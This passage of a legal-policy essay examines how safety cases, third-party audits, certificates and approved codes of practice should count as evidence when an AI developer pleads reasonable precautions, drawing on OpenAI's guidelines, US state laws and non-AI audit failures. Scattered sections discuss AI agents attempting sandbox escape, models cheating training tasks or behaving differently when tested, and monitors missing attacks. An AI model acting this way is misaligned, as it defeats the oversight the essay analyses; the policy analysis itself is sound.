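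OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples. Developers should remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would make the records much better evidence in court. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment inside or outside the company.

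OpenAI also tried to guard against one-sided argument. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that a colleague from outside the training team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause all affected training immediately.

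The dissent is the most valuable part for a procedures defence because it shows which objections the developer knew about and how it answered them. If the developer dismissed an objection without good reason and the objection later proved correct, the dissent would be strong evidence for the prosecution. A company might respond by choosing dissenters who are unlikely to raise serious objections. Colleagues also share an employer and often the same assumptions, so their dissent is a weaker check than an outsider's review.

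The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines were far better than existing practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on lists of risks, and he wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would also help a court, because they are early evidence of what a model might do, much as the ruptured duct in 2004 was.

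By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its own account of its practice, says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies on several layers of protection, because the July break-in showed that sandboxing alone was not enough. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a common standard under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, but left open who would enforce it.

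### What a court could infer

A good safety case should count as substantial evidence for the defence if the harm fell within its operating context and the developer did what it had written. The court would still have to look at how the harm got past the safeguards. In the cyber example, the developer would have a strong defence if an attacker used a new method of disguising requests, which 400 hours of outside testing had not revealed, and stole $12 million before staff noticed. If the attacker had instead spread the work among 60 accounts that all used one credit card, the safety case would show that the developer had known about that method, and the developer would need a good reason for not checking for it.

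If a safety case describes sound precautions poorly, the developer can make up for that with logs, test results and witnesses. The developer's position is much worse if the reasoning itself was careless, as in the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave's finding that proper care would have revealed the danger is close to a finding that the precautions were unreasonable. A developer that left a known incident out of its safety case should be in the worst position, because the omission suggests that it understood the problem and chose not to discuss it. But courts should not treat an honest but inadequate safety case as worse than none, because companies would then be legally safer writing nothing.

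A developer without a safety case should not automatically lose the defence, because it could try to prove its precautions from its risk assessments and test reports. But it would have to assemble the argument after the harm and persuade the jury that this was also its reasoning at the time. A frontier developer would find the lack of a safety case harder to explain after September 2026, when one of its main competitors publicly proposed that such documentation should be compulsory before training continued. Writing a safety case costs little compared with training the model, so a developer could not easily argue that it was impracticable.

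## What would an outside audit or certificate prove?

An outsider's review should carry more weight in court than a colleague's dissent, because an outsider has less reason to approve. How much more depends on what the outsider examined. An "audit" may involve checking whether a company follows its own rules, testing a model, or comparing the company with a published standard and issuing a certificate. Auditors do this work before the harm occurs, so a court would have to decide how much the result still proves about the day of the harm.

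### Three jobs called an audit

A compliance audit compares what a company does with what it has promised to do. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to test every model for hacking ability before anyone uses it inside the company. The auditor needs the framework, a list of models, the dated test results and the messages in which managers approved each model, and should be able to interview the people involved. If the auditor checks 20 models and finds 20 tests, the developer has good evidence that it was following the rule at the time. That evidence would help the developer if somebody later skipped a test and harm followed, because the lapse would look like an exception in a working system. It would hardly help if staff ran a test that was too easy, because the auditor did not assess whether the rule was adequate.

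A tester who has only the public version of a model can find out whether its filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Finding that out requires a version without filters, and preferably time to give it better tools or train it further, as a determined attacker might. To judge how an agent behaves inside the company, the tester also needs the internal version and the logs of what it has done there.

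Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt, which a court can estimate. If an agent completes 300 trial runs without trying to escape from its test environment, the true rate of attempts could still be about 1 in 100, because at that rate 300 runs would have a 5 per cent chance of showing none. A developer that ran the agent 50,000 times a month at that rate might face 500 attempts. It would need about 300,000 runs without an attempt to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The result also applies only to the version tested, so it proves much less once the developer has retrained the model or connected it to new tools.

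A certifier's access depends on the standard. For a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, but need not run the model. A developer whose certificate was valid on the day of the harm can show that it had a satisfactory process when the certifier last visited, perhaps many months earlier.

A developer could pass all three and still have a dangerous gap. Suppose the auditor confirmed that staff had run the required tests, an outside laboratory tested the public version, and the certifier visited only the products division. If an unfiltered research version then broke into a hospital's network, none of the three would have examined that version.

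### Illinois: an annual compliance audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The requirement applies to each developer from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

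As in California, these rules require the developer to follow its own framework, so the Illinois audit is a compliance audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the power to carry out the framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, or test a model.

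The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The Act does not expressly mention interviews or access to the models. The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It has good reasons to protect its secrets, but an auditor who could not keep notes would be a poor witness at a trial years later. The full report should still be available, because the developer must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

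The developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one indefinitely.

The Act does not make a favourable report a defence, and section 30 preserves duties and remedies under other laws. In a failure-to-prevent trial, a developer could therefore offer the report only as ordinary evidence. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to have the audit. Because every large developer would have to buy an audit, having one would not show unusual care, and the jury would need to read what the auditor found.

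In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. It also noted that Virginia had ordered officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations (outside bodies that assess AI systems) would be feasible.

### California: a shield that legislators removed

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements and criteria for choosing verifiers.

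An earlier version offered developers much more. Drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models as safe. If somebody sued over an injury or property damage that occurred while the model was certified, the court would have had to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The claimant could have rebutted the presumption, but the developer would have held most of the evidence needed to do so.

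Legislators removed that clause. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides instead that, in an action alleging that an AI system caused harm, an audit under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore consider the audit and still find the developer careless. The provision is not limited to civil claims, so it might also apply to a prosecution. The text also protects developers, since nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the scheme.

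A mid-2026 version of the bill would have distinguished minimum standards, based on legal requirements, from advanced safety standards, based on emerging best practice, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The distinction would have been useful in a trial over whether a developer's procedures were adequate, because an audit against an advanced standard comes closer to testing whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Under the enacted law, applicants to become verifiers propose their own metrics and methods, so two audits could involve very different tests.

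The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not review their own work, and a person who had a material role in the audited work cannot audit it for 12 months after leaving the company. Earlier drafts would also have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

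AB 1405 will help courts mainly through the records it requires auditors to make and keep. The auditor must report any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available, and must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A prosecutor could then see whether the developer had refused to let the auditor examine its internal agents. The law does not change the audited company's liability, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

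### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would separate checks on whether a developer follows its rules from checks on whether those rules are adequate. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with an express right of access to staff and systems. Very large developers, defined by revenue and AI spending, would also need an assessment by a federally licensed verifier.

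This verifier would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for the report to be softened first. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the question is whether the framework is adequate when the developer follows it properly. A court would need both reports, since a developer might have an excellent framework and ignore it.

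The bill gives the verifier a strong reason to be careful, because the government would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified did not achieve an acceptable level of risk reduction. This would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception might encourage a verifier to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, leaving a jury to work out which warnings were serious.

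Even a favourable assessment would not settle a procedures defence. The bill defines acceptable risk reduction as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with very large benefits could pass that test even if its developer omitted a cheap safeguard. A jury considering reasonable precautions, however, would ask why the safeguard was missing. The bill also uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, so the verifier need not consider a smaller break-in that could still lead to a prosecution.

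Six technology companies made a vaguer promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but a prosecutor could use it against a company that signed and then hired no auditor, because the signature would show that the company thought an audit practicable.

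### What happened when auditors stopped working for the companies they audited

The laws in Illinois and California and the federal bill all let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Good experimental evidence shows that this arrangement can produce false reports. Certain factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, involving 473 factories.

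The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, factories no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories.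 Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeated measurements or the bonuses. But it suggests that a ban on payment by results, as in Illinois, is not enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again next year.

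The results may not transfer fully to AI. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with the legal limit. No instrument measures whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, so a dishonest auditor would be harder to catch, and honest auditors might disagree. Gujarat also has hundreds of factories, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an auditor that lost one developer as a client would lose much of its market. Both differences make auditors' independence more important for AI, and the difficulty of checking their work also makes independence harder to achieve.

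### Brumadinho and the PIP implants

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against sudden liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to behave like a liquid. A dam with a safety factor of 1 is on the point of failure, and engineers generally looked for at least 1.3. In a May 2018 email, a TÜV SÜD engineer had predicted that the dam would not pass and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had replaced an earlier consultancy that was unwilling to declare the dam stable.

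In January 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. By the end of 2025, no criminal court had convicted anyone, and victims' compensation claims against TÜV SÜD were before a Munich court.

If a company in Vale's position relied on its certificate to prove it had taken reasonable precautions, the jury would need to see the calculation behind it. Vale's certificate recorded only the conclusion that the dam was stable. The calculation would have shown how small the safety margin was, and the emails would have revealed that the engineers expected pressure from their client.

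The certifier in the other case did not know about the danger. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and design documents so that PIP could sell the implants in the European Union. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, but PIP knew about most of them in advance and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never examined the implants or PIP's business records, which might have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, surgeons had given the implants to several hundred thousand women around the world.

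A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, but the certifier's liability has been much less certain. In *Schmitt* (2017), a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. In 2021 the Court of Appeal in Paris found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent towards other patients. European law now requires certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

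The PIP case matters in a trial of an AI developer because it shows that a certifier may do everything the law requires and still not examine the dangerous product. The manufacturer also controlled what the certifier saw. A developer could do the same more easily, by giving an outside tester a model with stronger filters than the one its customers use or by leaving a troublesome internal agent out of the records. The audit would be just as misleading if staff forgot that a research team was running an older version.

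### How much weight a certificate deserves

A legislature drafting the offence could give a certificate or favourable audit one of three legal effects. It could be ordinary evidence, which the jury would weigh with everything else. It could create a rebuttable presumption, so that the jury would have to find the precautions reasonable unless the prosecution proved otherwise. Or it could be a complete defence, which would end the case however careless the developer had been. A stronger effect leaves the jury less chance to correct a bad audit, so it should come with stricter conditions.

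| Condition | Ordinary evidence | Rebuttable presumption | Complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The jury considers who chose and paid the auditor | A public body assigns the auditor and pays it from a common fund | The same, and officials repeat part of every audit |
| Scope | The jury compares the audit with the harm | The auditor judged whether precautions against this kind of harm were adequate for the model involved | The auditor judged every precaution relevant to the harm |
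| Recency | An older audit counts for less | No material change to the model, its tools or its safeguards since the audit | Monitoring continued until the harm happened |
| Disclosure | Gaps in access reduce the weight | The developer proves that it gave the auditor all relevant tests, incidents and warnings | The same, and any material omission cancels the defence, even an innocent one |

An audit used as ordinary evidence needs the fewest conditions because the prosecution can challenge it in court. But the jury should see the full report, including its limitations, not just a certificate or summary. A developer that relies on one audit should also have to disclose any others it commissioned in the same period. Otherwise it could hire three auditors and show the court only the most favourable report, or replace an auditor who was about to refuse a certificate.

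A presumption would return the burden of proof to the prosecution, which goes further than adding weight to the evidence. That could be fair if an independent expert had already examined the developer's evidence thoroughly. It would be unfair if the expert had checked only that the developer followed its own rules, so an Illinois audit should never be enough for a presumption. Drafters would also need to say how strong the prosecution's proof must be. If prosecutors had to disprove reasonable precautions beyond reasonable doubt, a certificate could be almost as powerful as a complete defence, because specialists often disagree about safeguards.

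The conditions on recency would make the presumption hard to use. A developer that changes its models every few weeks could rarely rely on an annual audit, and even a six-monthly assessment would often be out of date. That is reasonable, because the new version may have caused the harm. A verifier could review each major change before the developer introduced it, and the presumption would apply only to changes the verifier had reviewed.

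The best argument for giving audits more weight is that developers need a reason to buy them. An honest audit creates evidence for the prosecution, especially if the auditor recommends a safeguard that the developer then decides not to adopt. If a clean report gives developers no legal advantage, they might avoid a voluntary scheme such as California's. This is a drawback of treating audits as ordinary evidence, but a legislature can deal with it by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has. It could also let a developer that acted promptly on an auditor's findings ask for a lower sentence.

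A complete defence would be a mistake at present. The conditions in the table would require continuous monitoring by people who could recognise an inadequate safeguard, and there is no standard yet for doing that with frontier models. A legislature might also relax the conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill's synopsis includes no requirement that an outsider check either document. A similar protection in a failure-to-prevent offence would acquit developers that were merely careless, the kind of defendant the offence is meant to reach.

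## Would the defence reward paperwork instead of safety?

The Illinois bill would have protected developers for publishing two documents. Some legal scholars think that even a defence requiring real precautions tends to drift the same way, because a company can produce convincing documents more cheaply than it can prevent harm. Their worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Courts can see a company's documents more easily than they can see whether its precautions work.
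2. Companies learn which documents earn them credit in court.
3. They put their effort into those documents instead of into prevention.
4. Harm therefore does not fall.

If all this is true, a developer could protect itself from conviction without making anyone safer. There is good evidence that courts give credit for documents and that companies notice this. It is less clear that companies neglect prevention as a result, or that harm stays the same.

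### What courts give credit for

American employment law has a defence much like the procedures defence. Since 1998, an employer has been able to avoid liability for some harassment by supervisors by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the help available. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, describes how many lower courts treated a written policy as enough, although the Supreme Court had not held that it was. In one 2002 case, a Tennessee government department won because it had a policy, a complaints procedure that the worker had not used, and a two-hour training session. Another court ruled that an employer could not prove reasonable care because it had a general policy against discrimination but none specifically on sexual harassment.

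The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* (2011) that grievance procedures and similar structures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in judges' reasoning. To measure this, they took a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They recorded whether each judge mentioned the employer's policies, treated them as relevant, or inferred from them, without asking whether they worked, that the employer had not discriminated.

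Judges made that uncritical inference more often over time, and most readily when they had to work out an employer's intentions from indirect evidence. A court judging an AI developer's safeguards would have a similar difficulty, because it cannot watch the safeguards work.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who won in the same sample. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on their policies without scrutiny. This was especially true of liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. This doesn't prove that the policies decided the cases, since a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may cite the employer's policies as an extra reason for rejecting it.

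In Edelman's explanation, companies respond to vague law by creating policies and offices. These spread until people regard them as compliance, and employers' lawyers then present them to judges that way. Safety frameworks may be following the same path, now that legislators in two states describe publishing one as industry best practice.

Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, are more confident in courts, at least after something has gone wrong. They cite an Australian case about a misleading advertisement by the mortgage lender Wizard, whose executives gave the impression that it had a formal compliance programme and a full-time compliance officer. Cross-examination revealed that compliance was only part of the head of risk management's job, and Wizard never produced its written programme in court. In another case, the parent of a company in a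 fire-protection cartel had introduced manuals, seminars and a computer course. None of the three managers involved attended any training during the cartel, and the company had no system to ensure that they did.

Krawiec, by contrast, thinks that outsiders find it especially hard to judge a programme after the event. Officials quoted by Compliance Week shared this concern because investigations typically happen years after the offence. Both views can be right. A regulator with time to cross-examine witnesses may well expose a hollow programme, but Parker and Nielsen's examples come from cases that the regulator chose to fight. In 2003–04, it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and took 20 cases to court. The Skansen jury was also not persuaded by a policy on an office wall. For an AI offence, the greater danger is therefore that a busy prosecutor reads a developer's impressive file and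 decides not to charge.

### How companies respond

Krawiec describes how American lawyers and consultants turned scattered court rulings into advice that policies and training were essential. In Australia, Parker and Nielsen drew on interviews with 100 regulators, lawyers, advisers and business people. One lawyer said companies under investigation asked for a compliance programme as "a strategy in minimising the penalty". Another complained that clients wanted speakers for training sessions but were reluctant to pay for audits.

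Parker and Nielsen then surveyed large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. They made an average of 29 telephone calls for each completed questionnaire, and 999 of the 2,321 companies they approached replied. They asked yes-or-no questions about specific practices to leave less room for flattering answers.

| Practice | Firms that had it |
|---|---|
| A clear system for handling customers' complaints | 91% |
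| A written policy on complying with this area of law | 45% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| At least half the staff at a seminar in the past five years | 21% |
| Regular outside audits to look for breaches | 17% |
| An employee disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half the firms had a quarter or fewer of the practices in the questionnaire. Parker and Nielsen call the overall effort "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". "Symbolic" is the least convincing of those words, because more than half the firms had no written policy, which is the easiest symbolic step to take. Almost all had a complaints system, but that also helps to keep customers. Many firms seem to have neglected compliance without trying to hide it. The survey also could not establish that having a policy led firms to spend less on prevention.

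Parker and Nielsen found that firms the regulator had investigated had adopted more of the demanding practices, even after they controlled for size and industry. A credible chance of investigation may therefore matter more than the wording of a defence. This is a problem for Slabe's proposal, because he expects few convictions.

### Whether harm falls

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of compliance programme that American federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none supported the idea that such programmes deter lawbreaking. In one, a researcher compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the enforcement actions that four federal agencies took between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. In the most recent, researchers found that the programmes did not reduce workplace safety violations, and that firms with more of the recommended elements had more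 wilful and repeated violations. The researchers speculated that some firms used the programmes to hide managers' involvement.

Another, more innocent explanation is that violations may lead firms to adopt programmes, since Parker and Nielsen found that investigations prompt firms to adopt compliance practices. Following the same firms over time, as these researchers did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

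Other evidence is more favourable. Parker and Nielsen found that firms with more formal practices generally reported better everyday management of compliance, which in turn was associated with better actual compliance. A 2012 survey of European employees, described in Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, linked formal ethics programmes to less pressure to misbehave and more reporting of misconduct. Both findings are correlations based on people's reports about their own workplaces. Research using injury records also found fewer injuries at workplaces after certification.

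A study of 974 employees may help reconcile these results. According to Ethical Systems' *The Ethics “Fix”*, formal measures such as training and advice hotlines predicted less deception only where employees faced strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. Frontier developers are under strong commercial pressure to release models quickly, so they may be the kind of company where formal rules help. But the study measured deception, and a rule that discourages lying may do little to improve a badly designed sandbox.

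How much this evidence counts against the defence depends on what the law would otherwise be. Krawiec objects to letting a programme reduce a company's liability. An easily won defence would weaken a strong deterrent if the law would otherwise convict every developer whose system causes enough harm. But if there would otherwise be no offence at all, even an offence with a generous defence would give developers more reason to be careful than they have now. Careful companies would still waste some money, because, as Krawiec points out, they also have to buy whatever programme courts have come to expect.

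### A complete report on a weak test

Suppose a developer's risk report has every section the law requires. In the section on cyberattacks, the developer accurately states that its model solved 2 of 40 hacking tasks, well below its capability threshold, but the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of success on any attempt, it will solve about 2 of the 40 tasks with one attempt at each. Its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, so an attacker who ran the model 20 times on each task would solve about 26.

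Someone checking the report against a list of required headings would find nothing missing, but an expert would want to know how many attempts the testers allowed, how long they gave the model, which tools it had and whether they tested the version that later caused harm. Even a test with ample attempts, time and tools can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

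A developer can also have its own model draft policies and risk reports, so a long, polished file is weaker evidence of effort than it used to be. Such a file can quickly go out of date. Yockey (2012) argued that American enforcement against foreign bribery encouraged static compliance programmes that could not deal with changing corruption risks. An AI developer's risks may change with every new model, so a static safety programme would fail sooner than one against bribery.

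There is little direct evidence of how closely AI developers follow their documents. METR's comparison did not cover this, and the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was a single disputed case. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should provide better evidence.

### Warnings that nobody writes down

The defence could also discourage useful writing. At a meeting about fair hiring and promotion at the American supermarket chain Lucky Stores, a consultant asked managers for examples of stereotypes. A federal court later admitted their answers as evidence in a discrimination case. Krawiec reports that lawyers now advise companies to hold "sterilized" training, in which managers avoid discussing prejudice and trainers write their materials with a future lawsuit in mind.

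An AI engineer might similarly hesitate to email colleagues that a monitor probably misses half of all attacks. If an attack got through, that email could be the prosecution's strongest evidence. The engineer could phone instead, or write that there is "room for improvement". The burden of proof discourages this to some extent, since a developer without frank records will struggle to prove its defence. But the company benefits from those records, while the engineer may have to explain the email in court.

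Companies may also send their frankest reviews through lawyers, because legal privilege lets them withhold some confidential communications. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the English Court of Appeal let a mining company withhold notes of interviews its lawyers had conducted in an internal investigation, because the company reasonably expected to be prosecuted. An AI developer might make a similar claim soon after a serious incident.

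Three changes would help:

- **Directions to the jury.** The judge could explain that a frank warning followed by a reasonable response is evidence of a working system. This costs nothing, but it would reassure only staff whose managers usually respond.
- **Protection for near-miss reports.** A legislature could bar prosecutors from using these reports while leaving them free to use the underlying logs and to ask what the company did next. Staff could then write openly, but a prosecutor might lose the clearest proof that managers knew of the danger.
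- **Disclosure.** A developer relying on the defence could have to produce every technical review of the safeguard that failed, including any that its lawyers commissioned. Advice about its legal position would stay confidential. Some companies would commission fewer reviews, but they would then have less evidence that they had checked the safeguard.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that companies appointed more women and members of minorities as managers when they had agreed to concrete goals and timetables for which the government would hold them to account. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. A court judging AI safeguards should similarly look for results, or at least for actions that required the developer to give something up.

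Records of how a procedure was used are the obvious place to start. In the cartel case, an attendance list was more informative than the training manual. For an AI monitor, the equivalent is a log showing each alert, who read it, how quickly they responded and whether they stopped the agent. Staff could still close alerts without reading them, so an expert should check whether the responses to a random sample of alerts made sense.

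Records of incidents and near misses are useful if the court considers whether the developer fixed the cause and whether the same thing happened again, rather than just counting entries. A developer that has logged 40 blocked attempts to leave a sandbox may be safer than a competitor that has logged none because it wasn't looking. If juries treat a high number as proof of carelessness, staff will learn to classify attempts as ordinary errors.

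Unannounced checks test people as well as software. A company could stage a mock attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without telling the staff on duty. PIP deceived its certifier partly because it knew about most of the visits in advance. Surprise checks are cheap, but somebody may tip off the staff.

Whistleblowers can tell a court that people ignored alerts or shortened tests. But they may have a grievance, or know only one part of the company, so a prosecutor needs documents that support their account. A policy protecting whistleblowers is weak evidence by itself that a company's procedures are adequate. In Parker and Nielsen's survey, 43 per cent of firms had written policies to protect whistleblowers, while only 13 per cent had a hotline for complaints about compliance. A court would learn more from whether anyone had used the policy and what happened to them afterwards.

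Staffing and budgets are easy to measure, and firms with more compliance staff in the same survey reported better everyday management of compliance. But firms can spend money on useless activities. American lawyers have asked employers how much they spent on diversity training, although Krawiec found little evidence that the training changes behaviour. For an AI developer, the most revealing figure may be the gap between the staff and computing power its safety team requested and what the team received.

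The most persuasive evidence may be that a safeguard once delayed a product, because the delay cost the company money. Parker and Nielsen similarly consider disciplining staff a good test of whether a compliance system is active. Neither test is conclusive, because a firm whose staff obey the rules has nobody to discipline, and a developer that builds in safeguards early may never need to postpone a release. The delay must also have come before the harm. OpenAI put a large training run on hold in August 2026, but that is evidence only of its caution after the July break-ins.

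A prosecutor could ask a developer these questions, and a file of policies would not answer any of them:

- Who was watching the monitor when the harm happened, and what did they do about the ten alerts before it?
- How many attempts, how much time and which tools did testers give the model, and who chose those limits?
- When did somebody last attack this safeguard without warning the staff who ran it, and did they notice?
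- What was the most serious concern that anyone raised about the safeguard, and what had changed a month later?
- What did the safety team ask for in the year before the harm and not get?
- Which release or training run did the company delay or cancel because of a safety finding? If there was none, what finding would have been bad enough?

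## Should following an approved code of practice carry special weight in court?

A jury could answer many of those questions more easily if an official code had specified in advance how many attempts developers should allow in a test, or how quickly staff should respond to an alert. An approved code of practice is practical guidance, issued by a public body, that has a defined effect in court under a statute. A legislature writing one into an AI offence would have to decide what happens to a developer that departs from the code and what a developer gains by following it. It could treat the two differently, as British workplace safety law does.

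### The workplace safety model

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives employers broad duties, such as keeping workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and approved codes explain what those duties mean for particular kinds of work. Section 16 lets HSE approve all or part of a code, whether HSE or someone else wrote it. HSE must first consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, then obtain the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. It must also issue a notice identifying the legal duties the code covers. HSE must follow the same steps to revise a code, and it can withdraw its approval.

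Under section 17, which deals with criminal trials, departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that the defendant failed to follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the matter it concerns as proved unless the defendant shows that it met the legal requirement in another way. HSE's *Proving the offence* calls these other ways "suitable alternative measures". The defendant has to prove them only on the balance of probabilities.

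For example, an approved code might recommend barriers between forklift trucks and pedestrians. If a truck hits somebody in a warehouse without barriers, the prosecutor needs to prove that the code was in force and relevant, and that there were no barriers. The company could still win if it proved that trucks ran only at night, when nobody on foot could get in. Disagreeing with the code or never having read it would not be a defence.

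Section 17 has no provision for a defendant who followed the code. HSE's codes usually state that following their advice is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters they cover, and a prosecutor would struggle to argue otherwise. But the assurance is limited to those matters, so a warehouse operator with perfect barriers could still be guilty if it had never serviced its trucks' brakes.

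### The online safety codes

The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives more legal protection to a company that follows a code. Ofcom must write codes recommending measures that online services can take to meet their duties, for example on illegal content. It consults representatives of the services, their users and victims of online harm, among others, and sends a draft to the Secretary of State, who can order changes on limited grounds such as public safety but cannot make Ofcom recommend a particular measure. Either House of Parliament then has 40 days to reject the draft. The codes on illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), and the codes on protecting children followed on 25 July, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025).

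Under section 49, a provider "is to be treated as complying" with a duty if it takes the measures a code recommends for that duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* likens this to a safe harbour. A provider may use other measures if it keeps a record of them. Ofcom must then consider whether those measures cover the relevant parts of the service and, where appropriate, protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. As in workplace law, a provider is not liable merely for departing from a code, but a court must take into account any relevant provision of the code that was in force at the time.

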